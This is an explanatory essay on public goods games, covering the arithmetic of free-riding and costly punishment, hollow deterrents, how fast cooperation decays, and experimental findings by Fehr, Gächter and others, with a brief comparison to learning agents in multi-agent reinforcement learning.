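# How Cooperation Unravels When Free-Riding Goes Unpunished, in People and in AI Agents

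## What is free-riding, and what makes a threat of punishment work?

A public goods game is an experiment on cooperation. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Economists use the game as a simplified model of situations in which a group does best if everybody contributes, but each member does better by holding back. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) lists many such situations, including paying taxes, teamwork, recycling and tackling climate change. Free-riding means taking a share of the common benefit while contributing little or nothing.

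### The game in numbers

The version that Herrmann and colleagues ran with students in 16 participant pools around the world is a convenient standard case. Four players form a group and each receives 20 tokens. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever contributed it. The players choose at the same time and anonymously, and then see what the others gave. The open textbook project CORE Econ writes the earnings from one round as:

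income = (20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contribution of all four players)

The 0.4 comes from multiplying the pot by 1.6 and dividing it by four. A contributed token therefore costs its owner 1 token and returns 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6 tokens for the 1 paid in, a net gain of 0.6. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the formula gives these earnings:

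| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

When everybody contributes, everybody earns 32. A player who then keeps all 20 tokens instead earns 44, a gain of 12 (0.6 × 20). The gain is the same on every row. For example, a player who stops contributing when only one other player still gives moves from 16 to 28. So a player who cares only about that round's earnings does better by free-riding whatever the others do. Each time, the free-rider gains 12 tokens and the other three lose 8 each, 24 in all. If all four reason this way, they finish with 20 each instead of 32.

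### How much punishment is enough

Many experiments add a second stage, in which players see each other's contributions and may pay to reduce another player's earnings. Economists call this costly punishment. In Herrmann and colleagues' design, each token spent on punishment removes 3 tokens from the target, and a player can spend up to 10 tokens on each of the others.

Suppose one player free-rides and each of the other three spends 2 tokens on punishing. The free-rider loses 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 tokens and ends the round with 26, which is 6 fewer than they would have had by contributing. Each punisher's total also falls, from 24 to 22.

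The would-be free-rider has to decide before knowing whether the punishment will come. Call the believed chance of punishment *p*. Free-riding then brings 44 − 18*p* on average, against a safe 32 for contributing, and it stops paying when

18*p* > 12, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

This is the deterrence condition. The condition is the same whether *p* is the chance that all three punish together or the chance that each punishes separately, because the average loss is the same. But the size of the penalty matters. If the three punishers spent 3 tokens each, the free-rider would lose 27, and believing that the chance of punishment was 45 per cent would be enough to deter them. If the punishers spent only 1 token each, the loss would be 9, and free-riding would be profitable even if punishment were certain.

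The condition assumes a player who maximises average earnings in a single round and feels neither guilt nor aversion to risk. Guilt, risk aversion, or an expectation that the others will cut their contributions next time would lower the threshold.

A spend of 2 tokens each is realistic for large shortfalls, at least in Boston. Herrmann and colleagues found that players there spent an average of 2.74 tokens, counting those who spent nothing, against somebody who had contributed 11 to 20 tokens less than they had. Three such players would cost a free-rider about 25 tokens, roughly twice the gain from free-riding. For shortfalls of 1 to 10 tokens, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens each. Three of them would cost the free-rider nearly 9 tokens, while holding back 10 tokens gains only 6. On these averages, a purely selfish player in Boston would have done best to contribute.

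The condition depends on what players believe, so a threat can work even while they cannot see any punishment. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) reports an experiment with the same payoffs and the same 1-to-3 punishment, with new groups in every round. In one treatment, players learned after each round how much punishment they had received; in the other, they learned only after ten rounds. Players who could not see the punishment contributed 60 to 65 per cent of their tokens, compared with 35 to 45 per cent for those who were told every round. Hiding the punishment plainly did not lower contributions. Whether it raised them is less certain, because there were only six sessions, and in one of the four with hidden punishment, contributions were as low as when players were told every round. The players expected punishment, and they were right to, since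 others were paying to punish throughout.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Punishing costs the punisher tokens, but the whole group benefits. If the punished free-rider contributes 20 tokens in the next round, each of the others earns 8 tokens more, including any who didn't punish. Gächter (2014), in *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order*, gives an example with two players, Alice and Bill. Alice pays to punish a free-rider, who then starts contributing, and Bill benefits without paying. Bill is a second-order free-rider because he leaves the cost of punishment to Alice, even if he contributes to the pot as reliably as she does.

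In the worked example, the deterrent fails if even one punisher drops out, as someone like Bill would. Free-riding gains 12 tokens. Three punishers together take 18 tokens from the free-rider, which is more than the gain. Two take 12, which only cancels it, and one takes 6, which leaves the free-rider 6 tokens ahead. Each punisher saves 2 tokens by dropping out.

If all the players cared only about money, and knew this of one another, nobody would punish or contribute. In the last round, nobody would spend tokens on punishment, because there would be no later round in which to earn them back. With no punishment to fear, nobody would contribute in that round either. The same argument applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Pathak note that "never punish and never contribute" is the only outcome of their game consistent with this backward reasoning (its unique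 subgame perfect equilibrium). Real players behave differently. Gächter attributes their willingness to punish largely to anger at free-riders, with little calculation of future benefit, and argues that this makes second-order free-riding less of a problem in practice than in theory. Deterrence then depends on the group having enough people who will punish out of anger, and on everybody else believing that it does.

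### Why a working threat is seldom tested

A deterrent that satisfies the condition does not need to be used, because the players contribute and there is nobody to punish. Gächter describes this happening in a 50-round experiment he ran with Elke Renner and Martin Sefton. Players punished fairly often in the early rounds, but in the second half the frequency of punishment fell below 10 per cent while contributions stayed very high. Bryner reports in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that the players also earned much more than those who played 50 rounds without punishment, partly because they spent so little on punishing.

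This is good for earnings, but it hides who is still willing to punish. Suppose that by round 40 half of the punishers are no longer willing to pay to punish. Nobody is free-riding, so the change has no visible effect. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010), by the mathematician Karl Sigmund and his co-authors, points out that when everyone contributes to the common good, an observer cannot tell punishers from second-order free-riders, whose number can drift upward unnoticed until defectors go unpunished.

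In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during actual play (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). The beliefs can be wrong about moves that nobody makes, and the situation lasts because nobody tests them. A group in which everybody contributes out of fear of punishment fits the definition whether or not the punishment would really come, because a player who never free-rides never finds out what would follow.

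A false belief about punishment may not last if people can test it. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) imagine a society that teaches its children that lightning strikes criminals. Young people who are patient enough to value what they learn for later use will commit a few crimes to find out, and they will stop believing it when they see that lightning strikes the guilty and the innocent alike. A false belief is more likely to last if it matters only after someone else has broken the rules, because people rarely get a chance to test it and have little use for what they would learn.

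By this reasoning, a belief that free-riders will suffer is fragile because any player can test it by holding back tokens once, though impatient players may never do so. A belief that players who fail to punish will suffer should be sturdier because players can test it only after someone has free-ridden. The parallel is loose because the formal result in *Superstition and Rational Learning* covers games in which players move one after another and each moves at most once, whereas players in a public goods game choose simultaneously over repeated rounds.

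None of this requires a player to hold beliefs in the everyday sense. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, remark that models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tracks only the reward each action has brought, can have very similar properties. Such an agent estimates the reward from free-riding without separately estimating *p*, and its estimate can stay wrong for as long as it does not free-ride.

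### Hollow deterrents, and two things they are not

A hollow deterrent is a threatened punishment that, if somebody tested it, would not be carried out or would be too small to outweigh the gain from free-riding. In the standard game, the players expect punishment to cost a free-rider more than 12 tokens on average, but it would actually cost less. The three potential punishers might all have stopped paying to punish, or they might pay only 1 token each, so that a free-rider would lose 9 tokens and still come out 3 ahead.

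If free-riders face an 80 per cent chance of an 18-token penalty, the deterrent is sound even though one in five escapes punishment. Seeing one free-rider go unpunished therefore does not prove that the threat is empty. How much it should weaken a player's belief in the threat depends on how firmly the player held that belief.

Two better-studied situations also leave free-riders unpunished and are easily confused with this one. In the first, which is common in experiments, **punishment was never possible**. The players know this from the start, so fear of punishment never supports their contributions. Any decline comes from what they learn about one another's willingness to give.

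In other experiments, the organisers **remove punishment openly**. Gächter describes sessions he ran with the economist Ernst Fehr in which people first played with punishment and then heard that it would no longer be available. All the players heard this at the same moment, and each knew that the others had heard it. Cooperation collapsed almost immediately.

When players **believe in a threat of punishment that is actually empty**, nobody tells them so. Somebody has to free-ride first, out of curiosity or by mistake, and find that nothing happens. What the others learn depends on what they can see. If each player sees only the punishment he or she received, the free-rider learns privately that the threat is empty. The other three know only that one player held back and whether they themselves paid to punish it, and they may have to infer the rest from the fact that the free-rider does it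 again. Measurements of how fast cooperation falls after punishment is openly removed leave out this discovery process, so they can't simply be used to estimate how fast it falls when the threat is empty but still believed.

### Measuring speed

For people, the half-life of cooperation is the number of rounds until average contributions fall to half their starting level. If a group starts at an average of 12 tokens and contributions fall by a tenth every round, the average drops below 6 after seven rounds. If the average instead settles at 7 tokens, cooperation has still declined, but it has no half-life because contributions never fall to half.

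The half-life depends on the starting level chosen. Suppose a group contributes 18 tokens in the last round with punishment, 8 in the first round without it, and 4 tokens four rounds later. The half-life is one round if counted from the last round with punishment, but four rounds if counted from the first round without it. If the deterrent is hollow, contributions may also stay high for a long time after the punishers have lost their resolve, until someone tests the threat. The half-life measures only the decline after that first test, not the wait before it.

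Researchers who train software agents usually count in training episodes. An episode is one complete run of the game, which may contain a single round or several hundred. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together, and an algorithm adjusts each agent's parameters based on the rewards it has received, typically after an episode or a batch of them. The programmer decides how large each adjustment is, so a decline in cooperation over 10,000 episodes partly reflects that setting. A frozen agent, whose parameters no longer change, may still react to information in its context, such as a record of earlier rounds, so the round is again the sensible unit for it.

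The half-life of cooperation can also be measured in clock time. Fudenberg and Pathak's sessions lasted about an hour and a quarter on average, and all but one ran for 20 rounds, so each round took about four minutes, counting the time for instructions. At that pace, a half-life of five rounds is about 20 minutes. A hypothetical population of learning agents might need 10,000 episodes of ten rounds each to lose half its cooperation. That is 20,000 times as many rounds as the people needed, but a computer that plays 1,000 rounds a second would finish them in under two minutes.

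Whether cooperation unravels faster among these agents than among people depends on whether we measure time in rounds, episodes or hours. To convert between these units, we need to know at least how many rounds an episode contains and how long a round lasts. Even then, we are comparing different processes, because a person who sees a free-rider go unpunished can change course in the next round, whereas an agent in training may repeat its old behaviour until its parameters are next updated.

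## What happens to cooperation when punishment is added or taken away?

Most later work on punishment starts from an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). In five sessions at the University of Zurich in early 1996, 112 students played the public goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The order varied between sessions, so the results show how quickly cooperation changes both when punishment is added and when it is removed.

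### The Zurich sessions

The sessions used the standard four-player game with punishment added. A player could assign up to ten points to each of the others, and each point removed 10 per cent of what the target had earned in that round. The first two points against a person cost 1 token each, but the price then rose, and all ten cost 30 tokens. A free-rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens. If each contributor assigns one point, each pays 1 token and the free-rider loses 13.2, more than the 12 tokens gained by free-riding.

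In three sessions, the computer reshuffled the participants into new groups before every round. In the other two, ten groups kept the same members throughout. Even in these groups, the program scrambled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so nobody could track a player across rounds or punish them for what they did in an earlier one. Participants knew that the first phase would last exactly ten rounds. They learned only after it ended that a second and final phase would follow, with the other rule.

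Average contributions, in tokens out of 20, came out like this:

| Groups | Order | Without punishment: all ten rounds | Without: last round | With punishment: all ten rounds | With: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled (2 sessions) | punishment first | 3.4 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Reshuffled (1 session) | punishment second | 4.5 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| Fixed (4 groups) | punishment first | 7.4 | 3.6 | 16.1 | 18.1 |
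| Fixed (6 groups) | punishment second | 7.6 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 |

All ten fixed groups contributed more with punishment than without it, between 1.5 and 4.3 times as much. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the players in these groups contributed everything they had, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. In one group, all four players contributed nothing at the end of the first phase and everything at the end of the second.

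The decline without punishment was typical. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which players at first contributed 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens on average, but 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round.

Players saw each group member's contribution in the phase with punishment but only the total in the phase without it, which could have skewed the comparison. In a longer working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) mention two extra sessions in which players saw every individual contribution but could not punish. Contributions were the same as in the main sessions without punishment, so the extra information probably explains little of the difference between the phases.

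Fixed groups did much better than reshuffled ones, and part of the reason may be that they punished harder. In Fehr and Gächter's regressions, players received 0.42 more punishment points in fixed groups, and 0.24 more in reshuffled groups, for each token they contributed below the others' average. At the typical earnings in each treatment, players lost roughly 1.3 tokens to punishment for each token they held back in fixed groups and 0.65 in reshuffled groups, while holding back a token gained them 0.6. On this rough calculation, punishment took away about twice what players gained by free-riding in fixed groups, but barely cancelled the gain in reshuffled groups. Contributions in the reshuffled groups also never settled on a common level. In the last round with punishment, only 14 per cent of those players chose the most common amount, 15 tokens.

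### When punishment arrives

In the session with reshuffled groups that began without punishment, contributions had fallen to 2.0 tokens by round 10. They jumped in round 11, the first with punishment, and kept rising to 13.1 in round 20. The average over those last ten rounds was 10.7, so if contributions rose roughly steadily after the jump, players contributed about 8 tokens in round 11, about four times as much as in round 10.

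Contributions in the fixed groups rose further. They had fallen to 3.0 tokens, but in round 11 all six groups contributed more than they had in round 1. Their round-1 average was probably 12 tokens or more, and it was at least 7.6, the average for the first ten rounds, because contributions fell over those rounds. The decline did not visibly reduce later contributions. With punishment, these groups averaged 17.6 tokens, slightly more than the 16.1 averaged by groups that had punishment from the start.

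The announcement of punishment was enough to raise contributions in round 11, before anyone had been punished. Fehr and Gächter use this as evidence against models in which selfish players learn only from past results, because such players would have no reason to change before the first punishment. They explain the rise by saying that many players expected some of the others to punish, and so contributed more right away.

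Actual punishment then raised contributions further. In the fixed groups, players who had contributed less than 20 tokens were punished in 125 cases, and in 89 per cent of these they contributed more in the next round, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. In the reshuffled groups, they contributed more in 78 per cent of 368 such cases, with an average increase of 3.8 tokens.

Contributions don't always recover when punishment is added. In the experiment reported in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, participants played five rounds without punishment and then five with it. Contributions fell significantly in the first five rounds. In the second five they did not rise, but the decline was no longer statistically significant, so punishment may have stopped it.

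### When punishment goes

Contributions fell just as abruptly when punishment was taken away. In the two sessions where reshuffled groups lost the power to punish after round 10, contributions dropped significantly in round 11 and kept falling until round 18, when they levelled off slightly below 2 tokens. In the four fixed groups that lost it, contributions fell from 18.1 tokens to 3.6 over ten rounds.

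The averages show no sign that earlier cooperation carried over once punishment was removed. Without punishment, reshuffled groups contributed 3.4 tokens a round if they had just played with it and 4.5 if they had not. Fixed groups contributed 7.4 and 7.6. There were too few sessions for small differences to mean anything, but a lasting habit of contributing should have made contributions much higher in the groups that had just played with punishment.

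The half-lives below are estimates, because Fehr and Gächter tabulate only the average and the last round of each phase and plot the rounds in between. Each range spans two estimates, one based on contributions falling by the same number of tokens every round and the other on contributions falling by the same percentage. Both curves match the tabulated figures. For the reshuffled groups after punishment was withdrawn, the curves flatten after round 18, as contributions did in the experiment.

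| Phase without punishment | Last round with punishment (measured) | First round without it (estimate) | Half-life from last round with punishment (estimate) | Half-life from first round without it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled, no punishment before | – | 7–8 tokens | – | 5–7 rounds |
| Fixed, no punishment before | – | 12–15 tokens | – | 4–6 rounds |
| Reshuffled, punishment withdrawn | 12.1 tokens | about 6 tokens | 1–2 rounds | 4–6 rounds |
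| Fixed, punishment withdrawn | 18.1 tokens | 11–13 tokens | 4 rounds | 5–7 rounds |

The estimates could be off by a few rounds. If average contributions never rose during the decline, they must have halved by the fourth round without punishment in the reshuffled groups and by the seventh in the fixed groups.

When punishment was removed, contributions seem to have dropped at once to about where they would have started if there had never been any punishment, then declined at the usual pace. The immediate drop is why the half-life of the reshuffled groups is so short when counted from the last round with punishment. Like the jump upwards, the drop resulted from the announcement alone.

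Contributions decayed at a similar rate in a separate set of six-round games, reported in *Justine Effect*. Without punishment, they fell from 10.98 to 2.98 Czech crowns, which implies a half-life of about three rounds. With punishment, they rose slightly, from 11.06 to 12.38 crowns. First-round contributions were almost the same in both versions, so in these games the threat of punishment prevented the decline but didn't raise initial contributions.

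### Punishing people one will never meet again

In a fixed group, a punisher can profit later if the free-rider contributes more after being punished. Reshuffling the groups makes that unlikely but not impossible, because two players could meet again by chance.

Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which no participant met another more than once in a phase. In each session, 24 people played six rounds with punishment and then six without. Contributions were slightly lower than in the ordinary reshuffled groups, but the difference was not statistically significant in either phase. Players punished below-average contributors about as heavily as in those groups, and still did so in the last round with punishment. High contributors did most of the punishing.

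In a 2002 study, Fehr and Gächter again made sure that no player met the same person twice. Cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. A punished player may well contribute more next time, but because the two never meet again, the benefit goes to other people and not to the punisher. For the same reason, punishers cannot gain from a reputation for toughness with the same partners, and nobody can contribute in the hope that a particular partner will return the favour. Fehr and Gächter call this kind of punishment altruistic punishment.

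So punishment can work without repeated dealings between the same people, though repeated dealings help a good deal. In the last round of the 2000 experiment, players in fixed and reshuffled groups faced the same incentives, since no rounds followed, and differed only in their experience of the earlier rounds. The fixed groups contributed 18.2 tokens on average and the reshuffled groups 12.3.

### Ten rounds against fifty

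Punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the punished, so high contributions alone don't make a group better off. In the first round of the Zurich experiment, groups earned roughly 40 per cent less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from round 4 onwards, and about 20 per cent more by round 10. Reshuffled groups earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds, and the difference was about 10 per cent by the end.

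Over ten rounds, the early losses therefore have a large effect on total earnings. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite several experiments, including both of Fehr and Gächter's, as evidence that groups often earn less when members can punish one another, although their earnings tend to rise as play continues. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report on research at the University of Nottingham, says economists there suspected the games had been too short.

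Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in 2008 by comparing games of 10 and 50 rounds, with and without punishment. Groups kept the same members throughout, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. Over 50 rounds, players came to punish only rarely and, despite their early losses, earned more overall than those who could not punish. The Zurich figures suggest that groups can recover such losses quickly. At the rate of gain in round 10, the fixed groups would have needed only two or three rounds to make up the loss from round 1.

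Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports a massive drop in average earnings in the fiftieth and last round, when players tried free-riding or punished others without having to fear the consequences. Gächter replies that a fixed last round is a poor model of real dealings between people, which seldom end on a known date. That is a fair defence of the main result, but 49 rounds of successful cooperation did not keep players cooperating when no rounds remained.

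Another objection, from Engelmann and Nikiforakis, is that the design restricted how players could punish. If targets can find out who punished them and retaliate, punishing becomes more expensive, and the later rounds might never become calm. In the Zurich experiment, players learned only the total punishment they had received, so they had almost no way to retaliate.

Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that punishment may use up resources a group needs for its next joint effort, which the standard game leaves out. In their example, a band of hunters beats a member for slacking in a fight with a neighbouring horde. The next day both he and his punishers are weaker, so they catch less, and the smaller meal weakens them further. But in the laboratory, everybody starts each round with a fresh 20 tokens, however much punishment took place in the last. Since players punish most in the early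 rounds, Rockenbach and Wolff argue, the damage could grow with time and wipe out the gain that Gächter and his colleagues found over 50 rounds. Hunters who foresee this might avoid punishing altogether, and cooperation could then break down for lack of a deterrent.

This objection is strong where punishment injures people or destroys the tools they work with, but much weaker where punishment is a fine taken from recurring income.

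Gächter and his colleagues compared punishment with no response to free-riders at all, so a milder response might have worked as well. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a 40-round experiment that tested one. With costly punishment, contributions rose over all 40 rounds. When players could publicly express disapproval but not punish, contributions rose for a while and then declined, so disapproval alone was not a substitute for punishment over the long run. In groups with neither option, contributions fell, recovered about halfway through, and fell again. Cooperation without punishment therefore does not always decline steadily, and ten-round games may miss part of the pattern.

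### When players can choose their group

In all these experiments, the researchers decided whether a group could punish. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the players choose. Before each of 30 rounds, 84 students each picked one of two groups. Members of both groups could contribute to the pot, but only one group let them also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target.

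At first only about a third of the players chose the group with sanctions. Over the following rounds nearly all the others switched to it, and most of them raised their contributions as soon as they arrived. By the end, nearly everybody was in that group and contributing almost all their tokens. In the group without sanctions, contributions fell towards zero.

Cooperation recovered differently here than in Zurich, where an announcement changed the rule for a whole group and contributions jumped in one round. The group without sanctions never recovered, but the population as a whole gradually did, as people left the failing group for one that already worked. The slow start also shows that most players did not see the value of punishment immediately and accepted the risk of being punished themselves only after watching cooperation decay around them.

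Some of the success probably comes from who moved first. Players who choose a group with sanctions at the outset may be more willing than average to contribute and to punish, so later arrivals joined a group where free-riding was already likely to leave them worse off. The possibility of rewards may have helped too, although punishment had three times the effect per token. Recovery was also easier than it would be for a population with only one group, because players could move freely and a working alternative was open from the first round.

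## Why does cooperation decay when free-riders go unpunished?

Researchers have two main explanations for the decline. One is that most people will contribute if others do, but give somewhat less than they expect others to give, so the average falls a little each round. The other is that many players don't realise at first that each token they contribute loses them money, and they contribute less as they find out. Both explanations fit the falling contributions in ordinary ten-round games, such as those from Zurich, so researchers need specially designed experiments to tell them apart.

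### Asking players what they would do

A conditional cooperator is a player who contributes more when they expect others to contribute more. An ordinary game doesn't reveal who these players are, because somebody who gives 5 tokens may be matching what they expect from the others or may simply like giving 5. To distinguish the two, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play the standard four-player game once. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table, committing in advance to how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution of the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens.

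The tables affected how much money players earned. After everyone had finished, a die roll picked one player in each group whose contribution would come from the table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. If those were 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player had written 5 in the row for 6, the pot received 23 tokens. Nobody knew beforehand whom the die would pick, so a selfish player had good reason to write 0 in every row. Because there was only one round, nobody could gain by building a reputation for generosity.

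Half of the students (22) wrote tables in which they gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, about 30 per cent, wrote 0 in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less the more the others gave. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average contribution exactly. Most of the rest gave less, and just 12 per cent of the entries in the 22 tables were above that average. Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that contributions would spiral downwards if people kept to such tables over repeated rounds.

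### How a small shortfall grows

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) tested this with 140 students in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. Each student filled in the table and played ten ordinary rounds without punishment, in groups that were reshuffled every round. According to their tables, 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free-riders. In every round, the students also guessed what the other three would give on average, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. The experiment thus recorded what each player expected the others to give, what their table implied they would give, and what they actually gave.

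Beliefs followed what players had seen. The estimated rule, in tokens, was:

belief now = 0.118 + 0.415 × (others' average last round) + 0.569 × (own belief last round)

A player who expected contributions of 10 tokens and saw 6 would next expect about 8.3, so beliefs moved roughly two-fifths of the way towards the latest contributions. The weights on the previous belief and the latest contributions add up to 0.984, which is not statistically different from 1. On this estimate, players lowered their expectations because contributions had fallen, not because they became more pessimistic by themselves.

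Contributions in turn followed beliefs:

contribution = −0.473 + 0.242 × (what the player's table implies) + 0.666 × (belief)

The average table was close to a straight line, starting at 0.956 tokens and rising by 0.425 for each token the others gave. Putting that line into the equation gives a contribution of about 7.4 tokens for a typical player who expected the others to give 10. That is more than the 5.2 implied by the average table, but well short of 10.

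Suppose everyone behaves like this typical player. They all expect the others to give 10 tokens, and they give 7.4 themselves. Having seen 7.4, they expect 8.9 in the next round and give 6.6, then 5.8 and 5.2 in the rounds after that. Contributions halve after six rounds. The trend in the real data was similar, falling from about 7.7 tokens in the first round to 2.0 in the tenth and also halving after about six rounds. The match is not independent proof, since the equations come from the same data, but it shows that contributions can decline this fast even if people give only modestly less than they expect from others.

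A simpler calculation shows how much the size of the shortfall matters. Suppose players forget their earlier expectations and give a fixed share of whatever they last saw. A share of 90 per cent gives the seven-round half-life of the earlier example, in which contributions fell by a tenth every round. The half-life changes quickly with the share:

| Share given of what the player last saw | Rounds until contributions have halved |
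|---|---|
| 100% | never |
| 95% | 14 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 70% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |

Players gave about a quarter less than they expected others to give. Contributions still took six rounds to halve, because players held on to some of their earlier optimism. If the typical player had expected exactly what the others gave in the previous round, contributions would have halved in three rounds.

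### Does decay need free-riders?

Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to test which part of this process causes the decline. They replaced the students with simulated players who always gave what they expected the others to give. Contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, even when the players updated their beliefs by the estimated rule. When the simulated players instead followed the students' real tables and updated their beliefs by the same rule, contributions fell and stayed close to the actual averages.

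Fischbacher and Gächter then gave every simulated player the same average table. This removed the pure free-riders, but simulated contributions fell almost as before until the last few rounds, when they levelled off while real contributions kept falling. They conclude that free-riders speed up the decline but are not necessary for it.

The average table seems to include the zeros of the 23 per cent of players who never gave anything. Leaving them out would raise its slope from 0.425 to about 0.55. That is still far below 1, so contributions would still decline, though they would settle at a higher level.

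Free-riders can also cause decay when everyone else fully matches what others give. Suppose a fixed group has one free-rider, who gives nothing, and three players who each give the average they last saw from the rest of the group. If those three each give 12 tokens, each sees an average of 8 and gives 8 in the next round. Contributions fall by a third every round, and by more than half over two rounds.

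### The same pattern in four countries

Most of this evidence comes from Western students. In *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (2023), Weber, Schulz and colleagues used the same kind of table with students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey, and analysed the answers of 360 of them. Conditional cooperators were the largest group in all four countries, and their share did not differ significantly between countries.

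The slopes of the tables did differ somewhat. For each extra token from the others, American and British students were willing to give 0.44 tokens more, Moroccan and Turkish students about 0.29. The students also made an ordinary contribution without punishment and guessed what the others would give. The averages, in tokens out of 20, were:

| Country | Expected from others | Own contribution | Contribution as share of expectation |
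|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.88 | 7.10 | 80% |
| Britain | 8.72 | 7.88 | 90% |
| Morocco | 6.22 | 4.63 | 74% |
| Turkey | 8.38 | 5.65 | 67% |

In each country, the students gave less than they expected others to give. Weber and colleagues attribute 37 per cent of the gap in contributions between the two pairs of countries to beliefs and 14 per cent to the tables. Beliefs explain the gap better for Morocco than for Turkey, where students expected nearly as much from others as the Americans did but gave much less.

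These games lasted a single round, so they show the factors behind decay but not how fast it happens. If the shares in the last column held in every round and players always expected what they had last seen, contributions would halve in seven rounds in Britain and in two in Turkey. Nobody has tested this projection, and halving would take longer in both countries if players updated their expectations more slowly.

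The same students then played one round with punishment. Contributions rose to 8.06 tokens in the United States and 10.39 in Britain, but did not change significantly in Morocco or Turkey. Punishment of people who gave less than the punisher was similar in the two pairs of countries, but the American and British students overestimated how much punishment others would use. Some of their extra cooperation may therefore have come from expecting too much punishment, and with only one round they had no chance to learn this.

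### The other explanation: learning what pays

Players who don't understand the game may contribute for reasons unrelated to what others do. They may think that giving is profitable, or try a middling amount to see what happens. As they learn that giving less earns them more, contributions fall, even if no one is disappointed by others' free-riding.

The economist James Andreoni considered this possibility in 1995 and, as Fischbacher and Gächter report, attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness" instead. But in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West (2021) note that early studies classed around half of participants as confused, whereas later work with contribution tables put the figure at 4 to 10 per cent.

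Their own argument starts from how hard the lesson is to learn. In the standard game, giving all 20 tokens costs a player 12. Meanwhile, the other three can raise or lower that player's earnings by up to 24 tokens, depending on what they give. A generous player in a generous group may earn more than a selfish player in a selfish one, which hides the cost of giving. Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence over their own earnings as

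influence = (1 − *r*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r* × (*N* − 1)]

where *N* is the number of players and *r* is what each contributed token pays to every player. In the standard game, *N* is 4 and *r* is 0.4, so influence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or one third. The smaller the group or the return, the greater the influence, and the faster players should learn to hold back.

One experiment tested the effect of learning alone. Its 216 participants put coins into a "black box" and saw what came out, without knowing that they were playing a group game in which the output depended on other people's coins. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence was 43 per cent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent of the endowment over 16 rounds. In the two settings where influence was only 11 or 12 per cent, contributions ended just above half of the endowment, with no sign of learning on average.

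Burton-Chellew and West found a similar pattern in 237 published games without punishment. Contributions began at 49 per cent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, a rate that would halve them in about ten rounds if it held steady. The decline was faster where players had more influence over their own earnings.

The effect of group size is hard to explain if players simply undercut one another. Conditional cooperators might be more patient when contributions do more good, but the models of this kind that Burton-Chellew and West tried fitted the data less well. Still, the data were averages from different studies, which are only indirect evidence of what individual players were thinking.

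### Experiments that separate the two

In 1988, Andreoni let cooperation decay and then restarted the game, and contributions recovered. Fischbacher and Gächter regard this as inconsistent with learning alone, because someone who has learned that giving loses money would still know it after a restart. A conditional cooperator, however, can see the restart as a chance for everyone to begin again.

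But their own equation does not produce the recovery either. By the end of a decline, recent contributions and beliefs are both low, so the equation predicts that beliefs will stay low. For contributions to jump, the restart must make players hopeful in a way the equation leaves out. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, the abstract of a seminar at the University of Trento, instead attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. If so, the restart is weaker evidence of kindness than it first seemed.

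A more direct test controls what players see. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, put 616 participants in Switzerland into fixed groups of four for nine rounds. Those who saw only their own earnings after each round cut their contributions by 3.6 percentage points a round, from 49 to 18 per cent. Those who saw only what the others had contributed cut theirs by 1.9 points a round, from 47 to 29 per cent.

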